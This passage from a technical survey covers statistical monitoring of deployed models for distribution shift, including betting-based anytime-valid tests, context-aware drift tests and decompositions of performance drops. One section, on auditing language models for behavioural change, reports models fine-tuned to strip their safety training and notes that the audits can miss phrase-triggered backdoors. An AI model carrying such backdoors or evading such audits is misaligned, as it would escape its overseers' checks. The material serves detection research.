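The Bonferroni correction can divide the significance level among weeks as it did among variables. With 1,000 patients in each batch and a level of 0.05/52, the smallest significant Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap rises from 0.061 to 0.087. But the hospital has to fix the number of tests in advance, and a model may stay in use indefinitely. The level can instead be divided among an unlimited number of tests, but later tests then get less and less of it. If week i gets a share proportional to 1/i², the 52nd test has a level of about 0.00001.

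False alarms also accumulate when a test is repeated on a growing sample. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that standard when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. When they kept recomputing it as data arrived, it was soon wrong at least once in more than 10% of runs.

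### Choosing the reference data and the batch length

Suppose a hospital's share of patients under 50 rises by half a percentage point each month. If each month is tested against the previous one, the gap is always half a point, far too small to detect with 1,000 patients a month. Testing against a fixed sample from before the model was deployed gives a gap of 6.5 points after 13 months, which is statistically significant. A fixed reference is therefore better at revealing slow drift, though the hospital should replace it after retraining the model.

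Some monitors add each new case to the reference sample. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out that after a shift, this adds shifted cases to the reference, which makes later ones look less unusual. The paper proposes a test that keeps the reference fixed.

Larger batches detect smaller shifts but take longer to fill. With a very large reference sample, a gap must reach about 0.086 to be significant in a weekly batch of 250 patients, and about 0.043 in a monthly batch of 1,000. A gap of 0.06 would usually show up only in the monthly test, while a gap of 0.15 would usually show up within a week. If a shift begins halfway through a batch, the cases from before the shift halve the measured gap.

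All these thresholds assume independent cases. Suppose successive readings have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation fades geometrically as the time between readings grows. An average of 300 readings is then only as precise as an average of 100 independent ones, and a two-sided test at a nominal 5% level gives a false alarm about 26% of the time. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes this problem in models that update themselves during use. Correlated forecast errors can make the monitored scores correlated, and overlapping data and the model's updates can make the problem worse.

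### Changes that should not raise an alarm

Admissions differ between winter and summer, so a test against a full year of data may flag every winter. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, let the analyst name a *context*, such as the season or time of day, that may change freely. In their example, a vision model may receive only images of wolves and owls at night. That needn't cause an alarm if the reference images taken at night look the same, but an owl in a daytime batch should. The null hypothesis is that cases with the same context have the same distribution as before. The test works as follows:

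1. Set aside about a quarter of the contexts in the new batch.
2. For each of these contexts, compute MMD between the reference and new data, giving weight mainly to examples with similar contexts. Average the results.
3. Train a classifier to estimate, from the context alone, the probability that an example belongs to the new batch.
4. Randomly reassign the examples to the two batches with those probabilities, and recompute the average MMD. The p-value is the share of reassignments that give a larger value than the real one.

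An ordinary permutation test would spread winter cases evenly over both batches, so a real winter batch would look unusual. Step 4 keeps most of the winter cases in the new batch.

In simulations, even a slight narrowing of the contexts caused ordinary two-sample tests to raise far too many false alarms, while the context-aware test kept to its nominal rate. Cobb and Van Looveren also divided ImageNet photographs into six broad groups, used the model's predictions as the context, and changed the make-up of some groups. The context-aware test detected the change better than ordinary MMD when only one or two groups had changed, and equally well when three or more had.

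The reference data must contain every context that occurs in the new batch, so a hospital with only summer records can't test its first winter this way. The test also ignores changes in the chosen context, even harmful ones. If the context is age, an influx of elderly patients won't by itself trigger an alarm, even if the model is much less accurate for them. The test is designed for a single batch, so using it weekly still requires a way to control repeated false alarms.

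*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for credit-risk models that allows a different change, in the number of defaults. It takes each month's number as given and tests whether the defaults are still distributed across the loans in line with the model's ranking of risk. A recession that multiplies every borrower's odds of default by the same factor doesn't trigger it.

### Betting against the claim that nothing is wrong

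A test based on betting keeps its false-alarm guarantee no matter how often the analyst checks the result. Suppose the hospital wants to test the claim that a model's error rate is at most 10%. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each diagnosis arrives, she bets 20% of her wealth that the model is wrong, at odds of nine to one. An error multiplies her wealth by 2.8, and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.8.

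At an error rate of e, the average factor is 2.8e + 0.8(1 − e) = 0.8 + 2e. This equals 1 when e is 10% and is smaller at lower rates, so her wealth can't grow on average if the claim is true. The hospital raises an alarm if her wealth ever reaches 20. If the claim is true, *Ville's inequality* limits the probability of a false alarm to 1/20, or 5%, even if monitoring never ends. This is because her average wealth is still at most 1 if she stops as soon as she reaches 20, and a chance above 5% of reaching 20 would by itself bring that average above 1. Statisticians call tests with this guarantee *anytime-valid*.

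If the true error rate is 30%, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by 0.3 ln 2.8 + 0.7 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.153 per patient. It must reach ln 20 ≈ 3.00 to trigger an alarm, which takes about 3.00/0.153 ≈ 20 labelled patients. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) gives the same approximation in general form, dividing the logarithm of the threshold by the average growth rate. The actual average wait is slightly longer, because wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

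The size of the stake determines which error rates the test detects quickly. The table compares the bet above with a smaller one, which multiplies wealth by 1.5 after an error and by 0.944 otherwise.

| True error rate | Labels needed, factors 2.8 and 0.8 | Labels needed, factors 1.5 and 0.944 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | wealth tends to shrink | about 245 |
| 20% | about 109 | about 85 |
| 30% | about 20 | about 37 |

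The bettor can also put half her wealth into each bet and add up the results. If the claim is true, the total still can't grow on average. An alarm at a 30% error rate takes about 24 patients instead of 20. She can also change her bets as she learns from past data, provided she fixes each one before seeing the outcome. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) adapts what it monitors in this way, because nobody knows in advance how the inputs or outputs of a generative AI system will shift.

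The guarantee holds only if each patient's chance of a wrong prediction, given everything that came before, is at most 10%. An overall average of 10% isn't enough if errors cluster, for example on days when a scanner is faulty.

A long period without a shift also delays detection. If the error rate is exactly 10% for 100 patients, wealth typically falls to about 0.00006. If the rate then rises to 30%, an alarm takes about 84 more patients, instead of the 20 it would take if the rate were 30% from the start. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) considers this the usual situation, since most models work normally for a long and unknown time before something changes. One remedy is to keep starting new bets. If this continues indefinitely, a false alarm will eventually happen, so the guarantee is usually about the average time until one does.

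### Monitoring the error rate with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas test for harm directly. They compute an upper confidence bound on the model's source error rate and update a lower bound on its target error rate as labels arrive. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a stated tolerance. The lower bound is a *confidence sequence*, which holds at all times simultaneously with a stated probability and can be constructed by betting. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities.

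The test needs some true outcomes, which may arrive late, and a measure of error with a fixed maximum. It doesn't assume covariate shift or label shift. One version tests the average error rate since monitoring began. It allows the target distribution to keep changing, as long as the cases are independent, but the average can hide recent harm. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 patients and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 334 patients to exceed 15%, even if both rates are known exactly.

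Podkopaev and Ramdas fed altered handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones and set a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest alteration to a person. With photographs and a tolerance of five points, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. The test therefore raised no alarm over visible changes that the model could handle.

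### Monitoring without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, make up for missing outcomes by using a second model to predict the first model's errors from the inputs. These error estimates can be inaccurate as long as they rank most of the badly predicted cases above the others. Using labelled source data, the analyst chooses the estimated error above which a case is flagged, so that, for example, at most 20% of flagged cases actually have low errors. In deployment, the method tracks the share of flagged cases with a confidence sequence and raises an alarm when that share rises too far.

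The false-alarm guarantee requires that cases with a high estimated error but a low actual one don't become more common. For example, if the estimator flags scans from portable machines and the hospital buys more of these machines, but better ones, flags would increase while errors wouldn't. The method also misses shifts that leave the inputs unchanged, as in the earlier example where two groups of patients swap risks.

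Amoukou and colleagues compared their method with one that monitors the average estimated error. On four datasets with simulated shifts, their method detected 83% of harmful shifts, compared with 67% for the other, and 11% of its alarms were false, compared with 41%. These figures are not strictly comparable because each method had its own definition of harm. They also used US census data to train a model to predict income in each state in 2014, then applied it to other states and years. There, 1.9% of their method's alarms were false, but it detected 48% of the harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm was weak evidence that a model still worked.

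### Adapting to harmless shifts

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) bet on how badly the model predicts each new labelled case compared with earlier ones. The *conformal p-value* is the share of cases, including the new one, whose prediction error is at least as large as the new case's. Without a shift, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bet on small p-values multiplies wealth by 1.5 − p, which is 1.4 when p is 0.1 and 0.6 when p is 0.9.

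Betting in both directions also detects changes that make prediction easier, such as an influx of young adults among the patients a model screens for sepsis. WATCH therefore runs a second betting test on the inputs alone. When this test finds a change, WATCH starts weighting the earlier cases so that their inputs resemble those of the new cases. The main test should then raise an alarm only if P(Y|X) has changed or the weights are wrong. On medical spending records with a harmless shift, the unweighted test raised an alarm and WATCH did not.

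The table shows how many cases WATCH and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas needed on average to detect a change in P(Y|X). In the first comparison, the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 1%. In the second, both methods kept restarting, with an average of at least 20,000 cases between false alarms.

| Data | WATCH, at most 1% | Podkopaev and Ramdas, at most 1% | WATCH, restarting | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarting |
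|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast in the first comparison, but barely faster on two of the three datasets in the second. The methods also detect different changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the model's prediction intervals miss the outcome more often, while WATCH can respond to any change in the errors that its weights don't explain.

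Prinster and colleagues have since corrected their theory by adding a condition to the general guarantee. Each new case must be independent of the order of past cases, given their values. They state that their experiments met this condition.

They also use the two tests for diagnosis. If only the main test raises an alarm, they infer a conditional shift. If both do, they infer a covariate shift too extreme to adapt to. In the outbreak example, both P(X) and P(Y|X) change, so both tests would eventually raise an alarm and the rule would wrongly indicate a covariate shift.

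### Confirming a planned correction

Sometimes the hospital already suspects what has changed and has a correction ready. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (Choi, 2026) tests whether such a correction predicts new outcomes better than the original model. After each diagnosis, the test multiplies its wealth by the probability the corrected model gave the outcome, divided by the probability the original model gave it.

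In the outbreak, the correction raises the risk from 50% to 80% for patients with the symptom and from 5.9% to 20% for those without it. A sick patient with the symptom multiplies wealth by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a healthy one by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Without the symptom, the factors are 3.4 for a sick patient and 0.85 for a healthy one. If the correction is right, wealth reaches 20 after about 20 diagnosed patients.

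The test doesn't need a random sample. It remains valid if earlier results influence which patients the hospital diagnoses next, but not if doctors choose patients for signs of illness missing from the records. Reaching 20 supports the correction over the original model, but it doesn't show that the correction is exactly right or that label shift is the cause. Choi's experiments use only synthetic data.

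A correction for covariate shift weights the source cases, and *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (Choi, 2026) gives a way to check those weights without labels. The analyst chooses averages that should match between the weighted source data and the target, and sets a tolerance for each. If 50% of patients in the weighted source data have a symptom and the tolerance is five percentage points, the procedure confirms the correction once a confidence sequence for the true share in the target lies entirely between 45% and 55%. An ordinary 95% interval that narrow requires almost 400 patients, and a confidence sequence requires more.

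Here the guarantee limits the chance of ever confirming an out-of-tolerance correction, and it covers only the chosen averages. The method assumes covariate shift, and its main version also assumes independent target inputs from one fixed distribution.

### Changed behaviour in language models

Many developers use a language model only through an interface, and its provider can replace or retrain it without notice. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, adapt betting to this situation. The auditor sends each prompt to both the original model and the current one, and a scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier scores, turns the original's score b and the current model's score b′ into a bet that multiplies wealth by:

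(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

The tolerance ε is the largest difference permitted between the two models' average values of φ, for any network the test could use. Dividing by exp(ε) keeps wealth from growing on average while the difference stays within ε.

Richter and colleagues first set ε to zero and fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of trials. When both sets of answers came from the same model, it raised false alarms in less than 5% of trials.

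Choosing ε means judging which changes matter, and Richter and colleagues based it on changes they considered acceptable. For toxicity, they measured how far Llama 3's scores moved when they changed only its sampling settings, which gave ε = 0.0038. With that tolerance and up to 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. The detection rate fell towards zero as ε approached the actual difference for a given version. For translation, they set ε to 0.0072, the difference made by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from a specialized multilingual model in nearly all trials after 100 prompts. The multilingual model was the better translator, so an alarm indicates a change but not necessarily a deterioration.

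The test can miss rare changes, such as a backdoor that only a particular phrase activates. It also depends on the scoring function, which is often another language model acting as a judge, and that model may itself change. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a separate stream of anchor observations to distinguish drift in the judge from drift in the system it evaluates. On two datasets, a conventional rolling test raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of streams without drift, while a betting test stayed within its stated false-alarm rate. A carefully calibrated conventional detector also raised few false alarms, but it detected a slight increase in the judge's leniency in only 8% of streams on one dataset and 40% on the other.

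In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) generate a fixed number of texts, 2,000 fictional reviews for each of five older OpenAI models, and compare them without a judge by applying Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to features such as vocabulary and emotional tone. These simple features could distinguish between models. The researchers combine the tests with either the Bonferroni correction or *Fisher's method*, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values but requires independent features. Features of the same text are often correlated, which can make the combined evidence look stronger than it is. A developer who repeated the comparison every week would also face the 93% false-alarm problem.

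## How is a performance drop divided between changed inputs and a changed input-outcome relation?

A random sample of new diagnoses can show that a hospital's model makes more mistakes than before, but the right response depends on the cause. If the hospital is seeing more patients of a kind the model always diagnosed poorly, retraining on reweighted old records may be enough. If the same symptoms now point to a different disease, the old records are misleading and the hospital needs new ones. Both changes can happen at once, so the hospital needs to estimate how much each contributed.

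### From death rates to error rates

Demographers faced this problem when they compared death rates. One town may have more deaths per 1,000 residents than another because its residents are older, because people of the same age die at a higher rate there, or both. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split such a difference into a part due to the towns' *composition* (here, the mix of ages) and a part due to their *specific rates* (the death rates within each age group).

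In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, both unaware of Kitagawa's work, published similar methods for wages. They used linear regression to split the average pay gap between two groups into a part due to differences in the workers' characteristics and a part due to differences in pay for the same characteristics. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) show in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that the regression method reproduces Kitagawa's when the outcome is yes or no, all explanatory variables are categorical, and the regression is fitted by ordinary least squares. The regression method also handles continuous variables. Kitagawa's needs only shares and rates, so two hospitals could use it without exchanging patient records.

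To apply Kitagawa's method to a model, the analyst counts wrong predictions instead of deaths and groups patients by their inputs instead of their ages. The *risk at an input* x is the model's average loss on cases with that input:

R_P(x) = average of ℓ(f(X), Y) under P, given X = x

Here f(X) is the model's prediction, and the loss ℓ could be 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. R_Q(x) is the same average in the target. The model's overall loss in the source is Σ P(x) R_P(x), summed over all inputs, and in the target it is Σ Q(x) R_Q(x). If only the inputs had changed, the loss would be Σ Q(x) R_P(x). Adding and subtracting this intermediate value splits the change in loss into two terms:

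change = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] R_P(x) + Σ Q(x) [R_Q(x) − R_P(x)]

The sum containing Q(x) − P(x) measures the effect of the changed inputs, and the sum containing R_Q(x) − R_P(x) measures the effect of the changed input-outcome relation.

### The split depends on the order of the steps

The intermediate value could just as well be Σ P(x) R_Q(x), the loss if only the relation had changed. The outbreak example shows how much this choice can matter. The model diagnoses the disease whenever the symptom is present, and it is wrong for 20% of patients both before and during the outbreak, but its errors move from one group to the other:

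| Patients | Share in source | Share in target | Error in source | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the symptom | 32% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Without the symptom | 68% | 50% | 5.9% | 20% |

Changing the inputs first raises the error from 20% to 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5.9% ≈ 27.9%, and changing the relation then brings it back to 20%. The input effect is therefore +7.9 percentage points and the relation effect is −7.9. Changing the relation first makes the error 20% in both groups, so the overall error stays at 20% after each change and both effects are zero.

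Both calculations are correct. Before the outbreak, patients with the symptom were much harder to diagnose than the others, so a larger share of them would have raised the error. During the outbreak, both groups were equally hard to diagnose, so their shares didn't affect the error. We can't tell from the data which comparison is right, because the mix of patients and the difficulty of diagnosing them changed together.

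Kitagawa offered two ways to deal with this. Her three-component method measures both effects from the source and reports the remainder as an *interaction*. In the outbreak, that gives +7.9 points for the inputs, 0 for the relation and −7.9 for the interaction. Her two-component method multiplies the changes in shares by the average of the two groups' rates, and the changes in rates by the average of their shares. This is equivalent to averaging the two orders, so the outbreak gets about +4.0 points for the inputs and −4.0 for the relation. In wage studies, researchers make the same choice when they decide whose pay scale to use as the reference.

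Some methods for predictive models fix the order in which inputs and outcomes are changed. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, change the inputs first and the outcomes last. They also split the inputs into two blocks, such as demographic variables and then diagnosis codes, so that each block gets its own term. Analysts should report the order they used, because a reader who assumes the other order could reach a different conclusion.

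### A distribution that source and target share

Both orders also run into trouble when some inputs occur in only one population. If the source records contain only adults, R_P(x) has no value for a child, so nobody can calculate what the error would be if only the inputs had changed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this with a method called DISDE, short for distribution shift decomposition. It compares the old and new relation only on a *shared distribution* S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both populations:

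s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The symbol ∝ means that the analyst rescales the values to add up to 1. If an input x never occurs in one of the populations, s(x) is zero. If the two populations have the same input distribution, S is that distribution.

The method then moves from the source inputs to the shared ones under the old relation, switches to the new relation, and moves from the shared inputs to the target ones. This gives three terms, and Cai and colleagues connect each with a remedy:

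| Term | Formula | What a large value suggests | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | Σ [s(x) − p(x)] R_P(x) | The target has more of the source's difficult cases | Reweight the source data and retrain |
| Changed relation | Σ s(x) [R_Q(x) − R_P(x)] | The same inputs now lead to more errors | Label new data or add inputs |
| New inputs | Σ [q(x) − s(x)] R_Q(x) | The model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source | Collect cases of that kind |

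The three terms add up to the total change in loss. In the outbreak, s is proportional to 0.32 × 0.50/0.82 ≈ 0.195 for patients with the symptom and 0.68 × 0.50/1.18 ≈ 0.288 for the others, so about 40% of patients in the shared distribution have the symptom. The model's error on this distribution is 23.7% under the old relation and 20% under the new one. The familiar-input term is therefore +3.7 percentage points, the relation term is −3.7, and the new-input term is 0.

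Swapping source and target only reverses the signs of the terms, because S is symmetric in the two populations. The inputs-first method lacks this property, and when applied from the outbreak back to normal times it gives 0 and 0 instead of −7.9 and +7.9. DISDE still involves a choice about order, since it measures one part of the input change under the old relation and the other part under the new one. Cai and colleagues call this distinction somewhat arbitrary and suggest treating the two input terms as similar in practice.

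The formula for S is also a choice. Cai and colleagues mention two alternatives, which make s(x) proportional either to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), or to p(x) + q(x) wherever neither p(x) nor q(x) is too many times larger than the other. In the outbreak, the first alternative changes the familiar-input term from 3.7 points to 3.1, and the second changes it to 4.0. The second result matches Kitagawa's averaging method because p(x) + q(x) weights every input by its average share when all inputs are common enough in both populations. Cai and colleagues report that their qualitative conclusions depended little on the formula.

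### Estimating the terms with a domain classifier

With one symptom, the analyst can count patients in each group. With dozens of inputs, most combinations occur once or never, so DISDE uses a domain classifier, which estimates the probability π(x) that a record with input x comes from the target. The procedure is as follows:

1. Measure the model's average loss on held-out source cases and on labelled target cases.
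2. Calculate α, the target's share of all the records.
3. Train the domain classifier on the inputs and compute π(x) for each record.
4. Give each source record the weight π/((1 − α)π + α(1 − π)), and each target record the weight (1 − π)/((1 − α)π + α(1 − π)).
5. Calculate the weighted average loss on the source records and on the target records. These estimate the loss on the shared distribution under the old and the new relation.
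6. Take differences between neighbouring values in the sequence: source loss, weighted source loss, weighted target loss, target loss.

When the batches are the same size, the weights are proportional to π for source records and 1 − π for target records. Records that could have come from either batch therefore get more weight than records the classifier confidently assigns to their own batch. In the outbreak example, the weights are proportional to 0.50/0.82 ≈ 0.61 for source patients with the symptom and 0.50/1.18 ≈ 0.42 for those without it. This weighting raises the share of source patients with the symptom from 32% to 40%.

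α cancels the effect of unequal batch sizes. With 9,000 source records and 1,000 target records, the classifier's π for a patient with the symptom falls from 0.61 to 0.15 because most records come from the source. After the correction, the ratio between the two groups' weights is the same as with equal batches.

These weights are also more stable than ordinary importance weights. If an input is 100 times as common in the target as in the source, importance weighting gives each source case with that input a weight of 100, so a few cases can dominate the result. DISDE weights cannot exceed 1, and the same cases would each get a weight of 0.99 if the source and target batches were the same size.

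As with the earlier tests, the analyst must evaluate both the model and the domain classifier on held-out data. To avoid wasting records, Cai and colleagues use *cross-fitting*. They divide the data into parts and compute π for each part with a classifier trained on the others.

### Decomposing by the outcome instead of the inputs

The same method works with any variable Z in place of X. Z could be a few of the inputs, the features a neural network has learned (as in an experiment by Cai and colleagues with satellite images), or the outcome Y. With Z = Y, the method measures how much of the performance drop comes from changed error rates among the sick and among the healthy, and how much comes from a change in the balance between the two groups.

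In the outbreak example, the model is wrong for 20% of the sick and 20% of the healthy both before and after the shift, so all three terms are zero, whereas the decomposition by X gave +3.7 and −3.7. Label shift leaves P(X|Y) unchanged, so the error rate within each outcome group can't change and the relation term is zero. A relation term clearly different from zero is therefore evidence against label shift.

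The table shows both decompositions for each of the three explanations for why the share of patients with the symptom rose from 32% to 50%. The two input terms are added together, and so are the two outcome terms. All figures in the table are in percentage points of error.

| Account | Total change | By X: changed P(X) | By X: changed P(Y∣X) | By Y: changed P(Y) | By Y: changed P(X∣Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
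| Outbreak (label shift) | 0 | +3.7 | −3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariate shift | +7.9 | +7.9 | 0 | −1.1 | +9.0 |
| Allergy season | +18.0 | +9.5 | +8.5 | 0 | +18.0 |

Unlabelled records can't distinguish between these explanations, but records with diagnoses can in this example, because each explanation makes different terms zero. The P(X|Y) term is zero under label shift, and the P(Y|X) term is zero under covariate shift. Neither is zero for the allergy season, because both distributions change.

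The relation term can be zero, however, even when P(X|Y) has changed. Suppose prevalence stays at 20%, while the share of patients with the symptom rises from 80% to 100% among the sick and from 20% to 25% among the healthy. Errors fall by 20 points among the sick and rise by 5 points among the healthy. The two changes cancel because there are four times as many healthy patients. An analyst can catch this by checking the error rates for the two groups separately.

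The choice of loss also matters. The outbreak leaves the error rate unchanged but raises the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities by 0.097. In the decomposition by Y, the two outcome terms are 0.038 and 0.059, and the relation term is zero. In the decomposition by X, the relation term is 0.074, about three-quarters of the increase. A team that used only the decomposition by X might look for a change in the disease itself, when it would only need to adjust the probabilities for the new prevalence.

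### Three experiments with census data

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on US census data from 2018, with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. They constructed three shifts of known types, then checked whether the largest terms in the decomposition matched those types and whether the suggested remedy helped.

In one experiment, the model was trained in West Virginia without information on education and applied in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Because education affects employment, leaving it out makes P(Y|X) differ between the states. In the other experiments, the model was trained on people aged 25 or under, or on data that overrepresented them, and applied to the general population. Employment is easier to predict for the young, most of whom are still in school.

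The table shows the terms in percentage points of lost accuracy, with standard errors in brackets.

| Shift | Familiar inputs | Changed relation | New inputs | Target accuracy | Remedy | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 (0.7) | 6.3 (1.2) | 1.4 (0.8) | 61% | Add education | 70% |
| Trained only on people up to 25 | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.0 (0.5) | 17.2 (0.3) | 66% | Collect data on all ages | 73% |
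| Trained on too many people up to 25 | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.3 (1.1) | 5.2 (0.6) | 69% | Reweight the training data | 80% |

The method attributed most of each drop to the correct cause. In West Virginia, the model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and the changed input-outcome relation accounts for about three-quarters of that drop. In the two age experiments, the relation term is close to zero, as it should be. In the first of these, the domain classifier relied most on age.

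The remedies are weaker evidence. Adding education brought accuracy in Maryland back to 70%, but education also makes employment easier to predict in general, so part of the gain may be unrelated to the shift. The researchers also knew which variable to add because they had removed it themselves, while in practice a team would have to guess which missing variable to collect.

Choosing a remedy takes judgement too. When the training data contained too many young people, the new-input term was more than twice the familiar-input term, which on a simple reading would suggest collecting new data. Cai and colleagues instead chose reweighting, because the training data included people of all ages and the familiar-input term was larger than in the other age experiment. Reweighting worked well, and accuracy reached 80%. New data on all ages had brought the model in the other experiment to only 73%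 on the same general population, so something besides the kind of shift must have affected how much the remedies helped, perhaps the amount of data or how the models fitted it.

After any retraining, a team also needs to check whether the new model still works for the old population. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on how much the loss on source data can change when one model replaces another. The limit is a sum of terms for generalization error, the difference between the models and the distance between the input distributions. It assumes covariate shift, so unlike DISDE it has no term for a changed input-outcome relation.

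### How certain are the estimates?

The terms come from samples, so they need confidence intervals. Cai and colleagues prove that in large samples their estimates are approximately normally distributed around the true values, with a typical error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This holds even though the estimate of π(x) may improve more slowly than that. The main conditions are:

- The true π(x) stays clear of 0 and 1 for almost all inputs, so that source and target overlap everywhere.
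- The inputs lie in a bounded region, where their density varies smoothly and never comes close to zero.
- The loss rarely takes extreme values. An error that counts as 0 or 1 always meets this condition.
- The analyst estimates π(x) by averaging over nearby records, and uses a smaller neighbourhood than would give the most accurate π(x).

Using a smaller neighbourhood, known as *undersmoothing*, makes each value of π(x) noisier but less biased. The noise largely averages out over many patients, while a bias would remain. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that there is no well-known, reliable way to choose automatically how much to undersmooth. Feng and colleagues address the same problem by calculating a correction for the bias, and warn that without one, estimates that rely on flexible machine-learning models generally can't support valid intervals.

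The proof supports intervals from a *half-sample bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws half of the records without replacement, recomputes the terms, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. The standard errors in the census table come from this method. They give a 95% interval of about 4.0 to 8.6 points for the changed relation in Maryland, while neither input term is clearly different from zero. Cai and colleagues recommend the ordinary bootstrap, which draws a full-sized sample with replacement, for routine use. It gave similar results, with a standard error of 1.0 instead of 1.2 for the changed-relation term, but they only conjecture that it is valid.

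The census experiments don't fully meet the conditions of the proof. The domain classifiers were random forests, and many of the features are yes-or-no variables that have no smooth density. In the experiment whose training data included only people up to 25, everyone older comes from the target, so π(x) is 1 for most adults and the overlap condition fails. The very small standard errors there may therefore be unreliable.

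### Little overlap, few labels and a poor domain classifier

The decomposition is only possible if some inputs occur in both the source and target data, and when few do, it rests on a small part of the data. If only 5% of target patients resemble source patients, only about 20 of 400 new diagnoses help to judge whether the relation has changed. At an error rate of 20%, an estimate from 20 diagnoses is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. In the outbreak, by contrast, the weights are so even that the 400 diagnoses are as informative as about 386 equally weighted ones.

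A domain classifier that is nearly always right, with high confidence, is a sign of low overlap between the datasets. Cai and colleagues note that the choice of inputs can cause low overlap unnecessarily. If the records include a variable that identifies the dataset, such as a hospital code, the classifier can separate the datasets perfectly even when the patients are the same.

Low overlap also affects what the new-input term means. When a model trained on adults does badly on children, DISDE attributes the whole performance drop to new inputs, because the source data include no children for comparison. The disease might present differently in children, or the hospital might have changed how it records their symptoms, but DISDE can't distinguish these possibilities from a lack of training data.

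Calculating the changed-relation and new-input terms requires target labels. The familiar-input term can be calculated from source labels and target inputs alone, so a hospital could calculate the +3.7 points in the outbreak before diagnoses arrive. That figure alone would be misleading, because the relation term cancels it. The labelled patients must be a random sample or have known chances of selection, because otherwise the relation can appear to have changed when it hasn't.

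A domain classifier that is too weak produces a systematic error. In the extreme case, it gives every record the same π, so all the weights are equal. The weighted losses then equal the unweighted ones, both input terms are zero, and the method attributes the entire drop to a changed relation. In the covariate-shift account, it would attribute +7.9 points to the relation and 0 to the inputs, when the true split is the reverse. A classifier that overfits produces noisy estimates instead, since it gives large weights to a few records more or less at random.

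A few simple checks can show whether the classifier is working well. The average of π over all records should be close to α, and among records with a π of 0.3, about 30% should come from the target. After weighting, the two batches should have similar inputs. In the outbreak, 40% of patients in each weighted batch should have the symptom. If the figures were 34% and 48%, the classifier would have missed part of the difference.

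Even with better estimates, DISDE could compare only two populations at a time. It also works only for losses that are averages over individual cases, so it doesn't apply directly to the error rate of the worst-performing group or to the F1 score, which combines a model's precision with the share of positive cases it finds.

### Why a large term doesn't identify a cause

Whether a difference counts as a changed relation depends on which inputs are in the data. Suppose that in each of two states, among people of a certain age, 80% of those with a degree and 50% of those without one have a job. If 30% have a degree in the first state and 60% in the second, the employment rates at that age are 59% and 68%. If the data don't include education, this difference is a change in P(Y|X). Adding education to the inputs makes it a change in P(X), because P(Y|X) is then the same in both states.

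Wage studies have long faced this problem. Oaxaca interpreted the part of the pay gap that workers' recorded characteristics didn't explain as the estimated effect of discrimination. But this part also includes the effects of anything missing from the data. *Decomposing mental health inequities* (2026), which applies the method to ethnic and gender differences in the UK, says the unexplained part includes the contribution of unobserved factors.

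For predictive models, Feng and colleagues note that the relation may change because of a real difference in how inputs and outcomes are connected, different measurement errors, a different definition of the outcome, or a missing variable. Each needs a different response. If a hospital has started coding the disease incorrectly, for example, retraining on new labels would be a poor response because the model would learn the mistake.

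A large input term can also have different causes, and the decomposition gives the same number whichever applies. Feng and colleagues consider a model that predicts hospital readmission and performs worse for patients with heart failure than for patients in general. Some diagnoses may be more common among patients with heart failure because they are sicker, in which case retraining may help. Others may only appear more common because staff document them differently, in which case changing the documentation may be the better remedy.

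Part of an input term may also come from cases that no model could reliably get right from the same inputs. Before the outbreak, half of the patients with the symptom were sick, so any rule based on the symptom alone would be wrong for half of them. The +3.7 points for familiar inputs come entirely from giving these patients more weight. Cai and colleagues therefore also decompose *regret*, the amount by which the model's loss exceeds that of a model trained for the population being evaluated. In the outbreak example, retraining on the symptom alone couldn't reduce the number of errors in either population, so the regret and all its terms are zero.

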